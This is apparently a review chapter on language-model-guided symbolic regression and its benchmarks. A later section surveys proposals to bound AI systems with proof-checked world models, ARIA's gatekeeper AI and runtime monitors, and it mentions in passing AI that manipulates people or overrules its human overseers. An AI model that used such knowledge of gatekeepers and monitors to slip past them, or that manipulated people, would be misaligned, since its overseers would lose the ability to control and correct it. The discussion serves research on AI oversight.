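The language model helped most with the bacterial growth problem, where PySR did no better than predicting the average. Biologists usually write the growth rate as a product of separate effects, and the invented equation kept that form, so background knowledge presumably helped. Removing the problem description from the prompts for the second oscillator made the results considerably worse.

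LaSR, which Grayeli and colleagues also presented in 2024, uses a language model to guide a genetic search. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how LaSR works. PySR evolves a population of formulas, and a language model describes in words what the successful ones have in common, for example "exponential decay". These descriptions form a library of concepts, which the language model uses to propose some of the next formulas. PySR produces the rest by its usual random changes. For the tank, the most successful short formulas all lack a reaction term, so the library would probably fill up with descriptions of linear cooling.

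### Recall or discovery

Researchers usually tested these programs on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures* that AI Feynman's developers had collected. A language model may be able to write those equations from memory. LLM-SR reached low errors on them within 20 rounds, and its developers took this as a sign that the model was reciting them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, also concludes that discovery is hard to distinguish from memorisation when the equations are famous.

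Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured recall directly. They gave language models the names, units and typical ranges of the variables but no data, and asked for each formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three answers had the right form. GPT-6 recalled 76% of the Feynman equations. A program that uses GPT-6 could therefore do well on this set without learning anything from the data.

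LLM-SRBench is designed to keep language models from relying on memorized equations. For 111 of its 239 problems, Shojaee and colleagues solved a Feynman equation for one of its inputs. The law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², would become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). They dropped any rewritten problem that a language model could solve without data.

The other 128 problems contain terms that GPT-4o invented after listing the ordinary ones for subjects such as reaction rates or population growth. An equation for a chemical reaction might combine the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, with the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The researchers checked that each equation could be solved numerically, had GPT-4o judge whether it was new, and asked two experts whether it was plausible.

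They measured *symbolic accuracy*, the share of problems for which a program finds a formula equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of the constants. GPT-4o marked the formulas and agreed with human markers on 94.6% of a sample.

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best result at release, finding 31.5% of the rewritten equations. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on the problems with new terms, but its table shows that LaSR achieved this on the 25 materials problems alone. When results are weighted by the number of problems in each field, the best combination of method and language model found about 14% of the new-term equations.

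Rewritten equations were also much harder to find than original ones of the same length. Memorisation probably explains part of this gap, but rewriting also introduces square roots and quotients, which may themselves make a formula harder to find.

Later tests produced even lower scores on the new-term problems. The table shows results from *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), by the developers of HarnessSR. The ranges cover three fairly small language models. The test has 129 problems because the released set contains an extra physics problem, according to the count in *Deliberate Evolution* (2026).

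| Method | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|
| PySR, without a language model | 5.2% |
| LaSR | 2.8–6.5% |
| LLM-SR | 4.7–5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 7.0–8.8% |
| HarnessSR | 10.3–12.7% |

SR-Scientist lets a language model explore the data with code over many steps. HarnessSR is produced by a process that improves the program around the language model, then freezes it before the test. Each recovers fewer than one in seven equations. LLM-SR does about as well as PySR, which uses no scientific knowledge.

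*From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) also found low scores, with 3.9–4.4% for LLM-SR and about 2% for a language model without a search procedure. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the language models differ and the marking was more conservative. A model marked each answer ten times, and people decided the cases where its verdicts differed.

### Good fit, wrong formula

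Methods with low symbolic accuracy often still make excellent predictions. LLM-SR with a small Llama model found the right formula for only 4% of the materials problems in the original benchmark, but on 88% of them its predictions were within 10% of the truth at every test point. LaSR with GPT-4o-mini found the right formula for 28% of the problems and met the 10% standard on 72%.

This is possible because many smooth formulas are nearly the same over a limited range, like the tank's equations with and without a reaction. Huang and colleagues give an example with 37 real measurements of a quantity that describes the proton's electric charge. GPT-5.4-mini tried several kinds of formula, and all those with results shown in the paper fitted the measurements about equally well. At the far end of the test range, about three times beyond the data, these formulas' predictions ranged from 0.09 to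 1.02. The model submitted a formula that predicted 0.34 there and did slightly worse on the test data than the best published formula. Eight of the fourteen language models in the study scored zero for fit on this problem.

Shojaee and colleagues found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy also predicted better outside the range of the fitting data. Data from outside that range are therefore a better test than held-out points from within it.

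A search may also discard an equation of the right form if the optimiser fails to find good values for its constants. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (2026) concentrates on this fitting step.

Symbolic accuracy is an incomplete measure. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) warns that an equation can match in structure without every fitted constant being right. An equation for the tank that made the reaction ten times too weak would still count as correct.

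### Changing the laws of physics

NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, also keeps agents from relying on memorized laws, by testing them in simulations where those laws are altered. In an example that Huang and colleagues describe, gravity weakens with r^1.5 instead of r², so doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. An agent can detect this change by measuring the force at two distances, but it will give the wrong answer if it recites Newton's law.

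Huang and colleagues wanted altered laws that were closer to current research. They collected 118 problems in six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about eight million data points, and used each problem in two ways.

In the *real* version, an agent gets existing scientific data and looks for a formula that predicts held-out data. A score of 50 means the formula predicts as well as the best published one, and 100 means perfect prediction. A separate *validity* score is the percentage of scientific checks the formula passes, such as whether a quantity that can't be negative stays positive. A formula that contains a table of memorised values gets a validity score of zero.

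In the *parallel* version, the agent gets no data and has to run experiments on a simulator, in up to ten batches. To build each simulator, several AI agents propose changes to a published formula, such as an extra term for how rock absorbs an earthquake's energy. A judge picks a plausible change, and the researchers fit the altered formula to real data and add realistic noise. The agent scores 50 for finding the published part of the formula, 75 for finding most of the added terms as well, and 100 for the complete structure.

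The researchers tested fourteen language models from seven companies, giving each a Python environment and up to 30 turns. This table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
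| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

An agent that always found the published formula and nothing else would score 50 in the last column. Only six of the fourteen models scored higher. GPT-6 was clearly the best at finding altered laws, 14 points ahead of GPT-5.5, but its leads in fit and validity were too small to be reliable.

The real and parallel versions use different scores, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The clearest gap is within the parallel version. On the 11 problems whose published formula every model could recall without data, the models found the published part 92% of the time on average, compared with 61% on the 46 problems whose formula none could recall. But they found the complete altered law only 12–13% of the time, whether or not they could recall the published one. The success rate for complete laws ranged from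 zero for GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6. GPT-6's rate was 39% on the problems that no model could recall, so memory can't explain all of its success.

These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the formulas. Its five-level scores exactly matched the consensus of human experts only two thirds of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one level. The researchers also ran models at medium reasoning effort, so the strongest models might do better at higher effort. Because AI agents invented the changes, the benchmark contains only surprises that a language model could generate.

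In one case, GPT-5.5 found a good approximation but missed the law. It had to discover how atmospheric carbon dioxide rises in an altered world where the true trend was exponential. It fitted an exponential but then submitted a quadratic, which earned 25 points. An exponential can stay within about one part per million of that quadratic from 1958 to 2026, but the two would differ by about 150 parts per million by 2100.

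Models often chose badly among good candidates. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini produce 20 formulas for each real problem and pick one. Increasing the number of candidates from five to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points, but raised the fit of the formulas it picked by less than two. When it chose from groups of five, 60% of its picks were worse than another formula in the group on either fit or validity, and no better on the other.

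### Systems that give the search more to work with

LLM-SR gives the language model a single score for each candidate formula, which doesn't show which part of the formula is wrong. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) scores each term separately. Its formulas are weighted sums of terms, as in SINDy, but the terms come from a language model, which proposes about five new ones at a time, rather than from a fixed library. Least squares fits the weights. For each term, the program then sets the weight to zero, leaves the other weights unchanged, and records how much the error on held-out data rises. It keeps the six terms with the largest increases and tells the language model which ones it dropped. A tree search explores different sequences of proposals.

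If the tank's rates of change were known exactly, this score would keep the reaction term from being deleted. Deleting the term without refitting the other weights would raise the mean squared error about 200 times as much as deleting it and refitting them. With the real thermometer, the fitted weight is too uncertain for the score to mean much. Like SINDy, the standard version can't adjust the numbers inside a term.

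On average, the method had lower errors than competing methods on six biological and clinical datasets. It also suggested a previously unknown link between chemical tags on DNA and pausing by the enzyme that copies genes. The researchers then treated cells, sequenced their genetic material and found support for the link. This experimental support is better evidence of discovery than any benchmark score, although supporting a link is easier than confirming an exact equation.

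In *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the language model write code to analyse the data before it proposes a formula. The code might compare the logarithm of the output with the logarithm of each input. For the planets, plotting the logarithm of the period against the logarithm of the distance gives a straight line with slope 3/2, which is Kepler's third law.

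To test whether such statistics help without background knowledge, they hid the variable names in a formula made only of products and quotients. With 12 rows of data, LLM-SR made little progress in 100 rounds. When it was also given a summary of how the logarithms were related, its error fell to around 10⁻¹³. On 17 of the rewritten LLM-SRBench equations, the full method cut the error from 0.23 to 0.067 with DeepSeek-V3.1, but it did worse than LLM-SR on the three biology problems. The main results measure error rather than the number of correct formulas.

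In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained the language model itself to find formulas. They generated 160,000 artificial equations, each with data and physical labels, and first trained the model to write the equation that produced the data. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding formulas for fitting the data and for resembling the true equation. Formulas that were unreadable or had inconsistent units received no reward. When solving a problem, the system makes small changes to its best candidates and also tries more radical alternatives.

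SymbolicLM found the correct skeleton for 58% of a Feynman test set. That looks far better than the scores on LLM-SRBench's new terms, but the Feynman equations are again from textbooks, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from recall rather than the new training.

*L2G-SR* (2026) presents a method that learns to guide the language model's search. With two small language models, the method had the best fit in all five parts of LLM-SRBench, and its formulas were the closest to the true ones in structure. A formula with a close structure can still lack an important term.

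### When a familiar law gets in the way

Prior knowledge seems to help most when the unknown law is a variation on a known one. It gave LLM-SR the general form of the bacterial growth equation, and it often gives agents the published part of an altered law, so only the new part has to be inferred from the data.

An agent may stop searching once it has found the familiar part of a law. In one of the altered worlds, the hidden law was a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All fourteen models found the published law, but none found the complete altered version. Noise may be part of the reason, since it can account for about a tenth of the variation in these simulations and might hide a small extra term. But GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake when it relied on a textbook equation for the falcons.

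With real data, the models beat the best published formula on 12% of the problems where they could all recall that formula, and on 36% of those where none could. A model that can recall a formula may stop searching for a better one too soon. However, formulas may also be famous because they're hard to improve on, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

For the tank, the result could depend on the wording of the prompt. If the woman describes "a heated liquid in a room", a language model will probably include terms for heating and cooling, as in the skeleton above. If she says that the liquid is acrylic acid, the model may well add a term for a reaction.

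## The plan to verify AI systems against machine-built models, 2023 to 2026

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a language model includes the tank's reaction. Even so, since 2023 a group of AI safety researchers has proposed basing safety proofs on models that machines help to write. They want the proofs to cover systems that people can't model by hand, and they expect AI to become good at the modelling.

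### Trusting the checker instead of the AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI systems from *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and running them on hardware that can't run anything else. People could let an AI they don't trust search for the proofs and trust only the program that checks them. This is possible because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check a proof with little computation even if finding it took enormous effort.

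In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety.

Proving that a virus is harmless requires a model of the people it might infect. Tegmark and Omohundro simply assert that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They list four steps for producing proof-carrying code: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Modelling the surroundings presumably falls under "knowledge", since it is not a separate step.

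### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, corrected this in 2024 by making the world model one of their three components. They rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. Several of these kinds use *probabilistic causal models*, which describe how the chances of an event depend on its causes and so predict what happens when somebody intervenes. The right-hand column shows each level applied to the tank.

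| Level | World model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller that somebody trained on the record and then tested |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they already trust | A language model that writes many programs, and gives enough weight to a published model of the liquid |
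| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A program in which a chemist has approved every line |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of basic physical laws | An equation that provably allows everything physics allows the liquid to do |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never sends a setting above 1" |

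Level 5 gives the most certainty, but only about statements that don't depend on how the world behaves, so it can't cover the liquid's temperature. An engineer can mix levels in one system, for instance by modelling the sensors strictly and the people around them more loosely.

Dalrymple and colleagues put probabilistic programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties. In the tank example, checking the model's predictions against the record would not reveal the missing reaction. An audit could reveal it, but only if the auditor noticed that a term was missing. The woman with the tank would not notice, though a chemist who knew the liquid probably would.

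A level 4 model could not leave out the reaction, because the laws of physics allow it. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect that producing and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computation. They suggest building the models in layers, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

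### Is the world too complicated?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each time step. A system that is provably safe in the model will then be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

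If ε is one in a million and a step lasts a minute, the formula gives a probability of at least 59% for a year of operation. The formula is correct, but it requires a value for ε, which the woman could not get from her record. When 100 programs written by a language model gave the tank a 0.6% chance of overheating, that figure mostly reflected how many of the programs happened to include a reaction.

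They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument that accurate prediction is possible, but the AI's predictions might come from a black box that nobody can audit. A verifier's model also has to cover everything that could go wrong, which is more than an attacker needs to predict to carry out one plan.

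Proponents also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to build such models. It means the approach is no worse off than its rivals, though the assumptions may still not be good enough to support a guarantee.

### What ARIA planned to build

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, backed this idea with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a *gatekeeper*, an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's proposed actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits. Technical Area 1 would build a language for writing models and specifications, and software for checking proofs about them. Technical Area 3 would apply the results to problems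 such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

Technical Area 2 was the machine learning. It had four goals:

- *World-modelling*: help experts describe a system and its specification formally.
- *Coherent reasoning*: work out efficiently what a model implies.
- *Safety verification*: show that an action or plan meets the specification.
- *Policy training*: train controllers that perform well and can pass verification, with a more cautious backup for situations where verification fails.

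The world-modelling goal covered most of the methods researchers had been developing separately. Dalrymple was aiming for levels 2 to 4. He wanted AI systems to read physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, extract mathematical models from scientific papers, and conjecture models from data alone.

ARIA intended to give a single British non-profit £18 million for all four goals. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and scheduled the work for 2026 and 2027.

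### Why ARIA cancelled it

ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities that Technical Area 2 was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team would add much less. He had already told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and one colleague suggested stopping at once.

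The graph that accompanied the interview showed how well AI systems do software tasks. Skill at these tasks doesn't guarantee skill at modelling physical systems, but later results give Dalrymple some support. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 was far better than GPT-4o-mini at finding altered scientific laws. But it missed part of the law more than half the time, and a missing part can make a safety proof worthless.

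The £18 million went to Technical Area 1, to build more ambitious tools more quickly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives the same reason as Dalrymple and adds another. The founders had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus has become less likely, so she wants to make society more resilient instead.

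The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. In September 2026 it began accepting proposals from teams that use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). Ammann points to an earlier success, the seL4 microkernel, a small verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

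Software is much easier to model formally than a tank of chemicals, because people wrote its rules. A proof about software still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, but engineers can look up most of what they need to know.

### From correctness to consistency

The plan still includes scientific modelling. Ammann lists climate, epidemics, ecosystems and economies among the possible subjects. She says the goal there is models that are more formal, easier to combine and easier to audit, "not certified autonomy". She thinks these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency" because their evidence is so varied and the causes so uncertain.

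Presumably this means checking that the parts of a model agree with one another and with the evidence, without trying to prove that the model is right. Such a check could show that an epidemic model assumes people stay infectious for five days when it predicts cases but for ten days when it predicts hospital admissions. This would help a government that has to combine several teams' work.

But consistency is a much weaker property. The tank's equations are internally consistent with or without the reaction, and both versions agree with the record below 38 °C, but only one predicts that the tank overheats. So for the fields where people most need help with modelling, the programme has lowered its aim from guaranteeing what an AI system will do to improving the models people use.

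### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said of the three-part framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to ask directly what might go wrong and why.

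He used Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine as an example. He said that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the material in human cells does. Even with perfect equations, a simulation would need a starting state, and nobody can measure a human body in enough detail to provide one.

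A more modest specification would avoid most of this. It could require the machine to refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and an engineer might well be able to prove that the machine does so. The biologists who write the list would then decide which sequences are harmless. This does move the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but to people who are better able to solve it, and it stops an AI from overruling them.

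He also objected that even small language models are far too large to verify. This objection is weaker against a gatekeeper, which checks the model's proposed action, or a smaller controller that the model helped to create, rather than the model itself.

### Bounds, well-understood domains and monitoring

Ammann and Dalrymple don't claim that a model can match the world exactly. They want sound over-approximations, including for the behaviour of people.

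They also limit the domains. Dalrymple's criteria for an early application exclude systems that scientists don't understand well, systems that are hard to measure, and systems where tiny differences at the start make the prediction unreliable. The difficulty should come from having "a lot of moving parts". An electricity grid is a reasonable candidate, unlike a conversation with a chatbot. The criteria are sensible, but people can only apply them using what they already know. The woman with the tank would say that it met all of them, because she thinks it involves only simple heating and cooling.

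The last part of their answer is to keep checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares new measurements with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup if they disagree. This could save the tank even if a verifier has approved full power using the model without the reaction. Suppose the monitor takes readings a minute apart, so its estimate of the warming rate has a typical error of 0.14 °C per minute. At 50 °C, the liquid warms 0.16 °C per minute faster than the model predicts, which could easily be noise. At 60 °C, the gap is 0.49 °C per minute, 3.5 times the typical error. If the monitor then switches the heater off, the liquid cools instead of passing 80 °C about half an hour later.

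In this case the monitor keeps the tank safe after the proof has failed. But the backup also depends on a model. Switching off the heater works only below about 92 °C, because above that temperature the reaction produces heat faster than the room can remove it. A more reactive liquid might reach that point before the monitor detects a problem. Monitoring also needs sensors in the right places, and the tank at Himeji had too few thermometers.

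Critics of the programme also object that nobody has shown over-approximation can be both sound and useful in a hard domain. It is especially hard to see what a useful bound on human psychology would look like, or how a verifier could use one to prove that an AI won't manipulate somebody. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes sound over-approximation of a wide range of domains as an "ultimate goal".

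The critics have shown that a proof can't replace evidence for the model, and that the broad claims of 2023 went far beyond what anyone could support. They haven't shown that good enough models are impossible, and the brake tests by Lützow and colleagues suggest that useful bounds are possible for at least some machinery. Ammann and Dalrymple have a good case for trying the method where the science is well established. For domains involving human behaviour or unfamiliar biology, they have so far offered only a research plan.

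### No complete demonstration yet

A convincing demonstration would have an AI write a model of a physical system, test the model against that system, and check a safety guarantee that depends on the model. A limited search found no example from 2025 or 2026, though several projects have done part of this work.

In most of this research, AI writes the program or plan and the model comes from elsewhere. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, describes a method that turns AI-written robot programs into simple state diagrams and checks the diagrams against safety rules. A verified program can still be unsafe if an action's real effect differs from the one in the model.

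In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), a language model proposes physical designs, and a separate program certifies each one, rejects it as impossible or marks it as unknown. The program calculates the quantities it certifies from fixed inputs, so the language model can't get a bad design certified by supplying a false number. The program gave no false certificates in 80 trials designed to fool it, but its physics didn't come from the language model.

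*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* comes closer to the full idea, but it is a proposal. A language model would use observations from an agent's first steps in a new environment to write a world model in PRISM, a language for describing systems that behave partly at random. A verifier would check the program and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified, which requires detecting where the model lacks data.

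If a language model wrote the starting model, the procedure that Lützow and colleagues used on car brakes could supply some of the missing evidence. For the tank, though, runs below 38 °C would hardly widen that model's uncertainty, and the resulting guarantee would not cover full power.

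## Checking a machine-written model against physics

Heating the tank above 38 °C to test a model is risky, but a modeller can check the model against the laws of physics without experimenting on the tank. Most of these checks need no data. The table lists seven in order of effort, from a careful reading of the equation to several runs of the simulator.

| Check | Question | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
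| Units | Do terms that are added together have the same units? | dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20) + 1,600u, if 1,600 is the heater's power in kJ per minute |
| Sign | Can a quantity that must be positive go negative? | An ingredient that starts at 1 gram and disappears at 0.3 grams a minute, even after it runs out |
| Conservation | Do the totals add up? | A reaction that turns one glucose molecule (six carbon atoms) into three of pyruvate (three each) |
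| Symmetry | Does swapping two interchangeable things change the answer? | Two stars whose orbital period is √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) |
| Limits | Is the answer sensible at the extremes? | A surface that holds (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) of a gas at pressure p |
| Stability | Does a small disturbance grow when it should die away? | Tea with dT/dt = 0.1(T − 20), which gets hotter forever if it starts at 21 °C |
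| Convergence | Does halving the time step leave the result almost unchanged? | Tea at 80 °C, simulated in steps of 25 minutes, which goes to −70 °C and then 155 °C |

The equation in the last row is right, with a cooling rate of 0.1 per minute, and the only error is that the time step is too long. With steps of 0.1 minutes, the tea is at 41.96 °C after ten minutes. Halving the step changes this by 0.06 °C, and halving it again changes it by 0.03 °C, so the result is converging.

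*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) obtained the formulas in the symmetry and limit examples by symbolic regression on real measurements, the first from pairs of stars and the second from methane sticking to mica. The star formula almost matches Kepler's third law, which contains the unweighted sum m₁ + m₂. A modeller can infer from symmetry alone that the two masses need equal weights. The gas formula fits its data well, but near zero pressure it predicts that the surface holds a huge negative amount of gas.

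Biologists have automated some of these checks because their models can contain thousands of reactions. MEMOTE, a free test suite for models of metabolism, includes checks that each reaction balances its atoms and electric charge. A single reaction that creates carbon could let a simulated cell grow without food.

Language models still fail such checks fairly often, as the validity scores measured by Huang and colleagues showed.

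### Heat from nowhere

The model that least squares fitted to the tank's six rows was

dT/dt = 0.0446 − 0.0934(T − 20) + 4u

Its units are consistent, but that is weak evidence, because a fitted weight can take whatever units the equation needs. The units check is more useful when the constants have their own physical meaning, like the heater's power in the table.

The energy check reveals more. With the heater off and the liquid and the room both at 20 °C, nothing in the model should heat the liquid, yet it warms by 0.045 °C a minute. At the 400 kJ per °C used for the tank in the engineer's energy balance, this warming requires about 300 watts from no known source.

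One response is to ask what produces the heat. The room might really be at 20.5 °C, or the heater might draw about 1% of its full power when off. A stirrer would also add some heat. The woman can check each of these fairly easily, and if none explains the heat, she should suspect the liquid.

The other response is to delete the constant and refit, as SINDy did at the higher threshold of 0.05. This leaves

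dT/dt = −0.091(T − 20) + 4.06u

This model passes the energy check. Its largest error on the six rows is 0.05 °C per minute, well below the thermometer's error of 0.14, so the fit is no reason to reject it. But the only visible sign of the reaction is gone, and the model predicts that the tank levels off at about 65 °C at full power.

Deleting the constant is easy to defend statistically. With her thermometer, the constant has a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice its value. She would need about 140 rows for the constant to reach twice its standard error. That is a tenth of the 1,400 rows she would need to detect the reaction term directly, so the unexplained heat is a clue that takes relatively little data to find.

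The clue can also disappear without anyone deleting it. A language model might write a skeleton for the tank that leaves the room's temperature for the optimiser to fit. The optimiser would set it to about 20.5 °C, and the tank model would then have no unexplained heat. Somebody would notice the error only by comparing that number with a thermometer on the wall.

### Building the checks into the search

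A search program can also apply checks while it looks for a formula. In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) present PhySO, which checks units this way. They argue that checking units only afterwards wastes most of the computation, because the vast majority of candidate formulas are physically meaningless, and that the "best" formula found may be meaningless too.

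In PhySO, a neural network writes each formula one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, the program works out what units that symbol must have. For example, if the formula has to give a velocity and the network has already written "v₀ +", where v₀ is a velocity, what follows must also be a velocity. A distance x alone is not allowed, but x divided by a time t is. In an example with six available symbols and formulas five symbols long, this rule cuts the number of candidates from 268 to 6. Tenachi and colleagues compared PhySO with 17 other programs on 120 textbook equations and report that PhySO did best once the noise exceeded 0.1%.

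Checking units would not help much with the tank. The reaction term and the unexplained constant are both in °C per minute, so either would pass the check.

Sparse regression can enforce conservation laws by linking the weights of terms in different equations. In an epidemic model, people who leave the susceptible group (S) through infection enter the infectious group (I), so the weight of the SI term in dS/dt must be minus its weight in dI/dt. Constrained versions of SINDy solve the least-squares problem subject to constraints like this one, so the total population in the fitted model stays constant.

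For the tank, the corresponding constraint would be that the liquid doesn't warm at 20 °C with the heater off. This constraint is false, because the true equation gives warming of 0.05 °C per minute there. It would lead directly to the model without the constant, so the woman would never see the constant. Energy conservation holds for the real tank, but the modeller combined it with a mistaken list of heat sources.

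*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies more varied checks. A language model reads the description of a problem and suggests facts that any correct formula should respect, for example that bacteria grow more slowly in extreme heat or acidity. Human experts compare the suggestions with the data and discard the bad ones, and the language model turns the rest into short test programs. A language model then searches for formulas, much as in LLM-SR.

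Formulas that fail the tests stay in the search at first, with a penalty that grows as the search goes on. On the bacterial growth problem, the method's squared error outside the range of the fitting data was 0.0016 times the variance, compared with 0.30 times when the researchers discarded failing formulas immediately. Within the range, the two versions did equally well. An early formula that breaks a rule may be only a small change away from a good one, as PySR's developer also found with pointless formulas.

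The researchers also tried false rules, including one that the bacteria grow best at 15 °C instead of 37 °C. The results were about as bad as with no rules. They were no worse because the data could still outweigh the false rules. This is reassuring when the data clearly contradict the false rule, but the tank's record barely contradicts a rule against unexplained heat, so it could not outweigh such a rule.

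Xiao and colleagues prove that if the true formula obeys every rule, the rules improve a bound on how badly a formula can do on new data. They also found that cutting the data from 50% to 5% of the original amount hardly affected accuracy, because by then the rules determined most of the result. A user with little data would therefore get a formula that mostly reflects what the experts already believed.

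### Deriving formulas from axioms

A stricter test is whether a formula follows from established theory. AI-Descartes uses symbolic regression to propose formulas, then passes them to a theorem prover along with axioms describing the relevant science.

Take the methane on mica. Langmuir's theory says that the surface has S₀ sites, each of which can hold one molecule. If q sites are occupied, S₀ − q are empty. Molecules land at a rate k₁p(S₀ − q), where p is the pressure, and leave at a rate k₂q. At equilibrium these rates are equal, so

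q = S₀Kp/(1 + Kp), where K = k₁/k₂

One formula from the data was q = p/(0.00927p + 0.0759). The prover can't derive 0.00927 from the theory, so the program replaces both numbers with unknown positive constants and checks whether any values make the formula follow from the axioms. The formula does follow, with S₀ about 108 and K about 0.12.

The formula in the table of checks fits the same data better than the derivable formula, with a largest error of 4.9% compared with 12.6%. The prover ran out of time before deciding whether it follows from the axioms. In a separate check, it had only two of the five properties the researchers expected, such as predicting that no gas is held at zero pressure, while the derivable formula had all five. So there is a good theoretical reason to prefer the derivable formula, even though it fits the data less well.

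This preference can also be a mistake. For another gas, isobutane on a material called silicalite, the prover again confirmed that a formula of Langmuir's simple form followed from the axioms, but the axioms did not suit the material, and the formula was wrong by up to 51% on the data. A formula equivalent to a version of the theory with two kinds of site stayed within 10%.

Cornelio and colleagues also compare formulas with the axioms outside the range of the data. For the solar system, the regression found a formula, accurate to within 0.6%, that gives each planet's period from its distance alone. Widening the range of masses tenfold showed that the formula should also depend on mass. The same method would reveal the tank's missing reaction if the axioms included one. AI-Descartes requires its axioms to be correct and complete, which its developers list as a limitation.

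AI Hilbert uses the axioms while it searches, and can work without some of them. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) write every axiom as a polynomial that equals zero. Multiplying these polynomials by other polynomials and adding the results gives another polynomial that must equal zero. The program looks for a combination that contains only measurable quantities and fits the data.

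One of their examples is the speed v that an object of mass m needs to escape from a planet of mass M and radius r. K stands for the object's kinetic energy and U for its potential energy, at the start (1) and at the end (2). The axioms are:

- A: K₁ − ½mv² = 0
- B: K₂ = 0
- C: U₁r + GMm = 0
- D: U₂ = 0
- E: K₁ + U₁ − K₂ − U₂ = 0

The combination 2rA − 2rB + 2C − 2rD − 2rE makes all the energies cancel and leaves

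2GMm − mv²r = 0

which gives v = √(2GM/r), the textbook answer. The multipliers are a complete proof, and anyone can check it by expanding the brackets.

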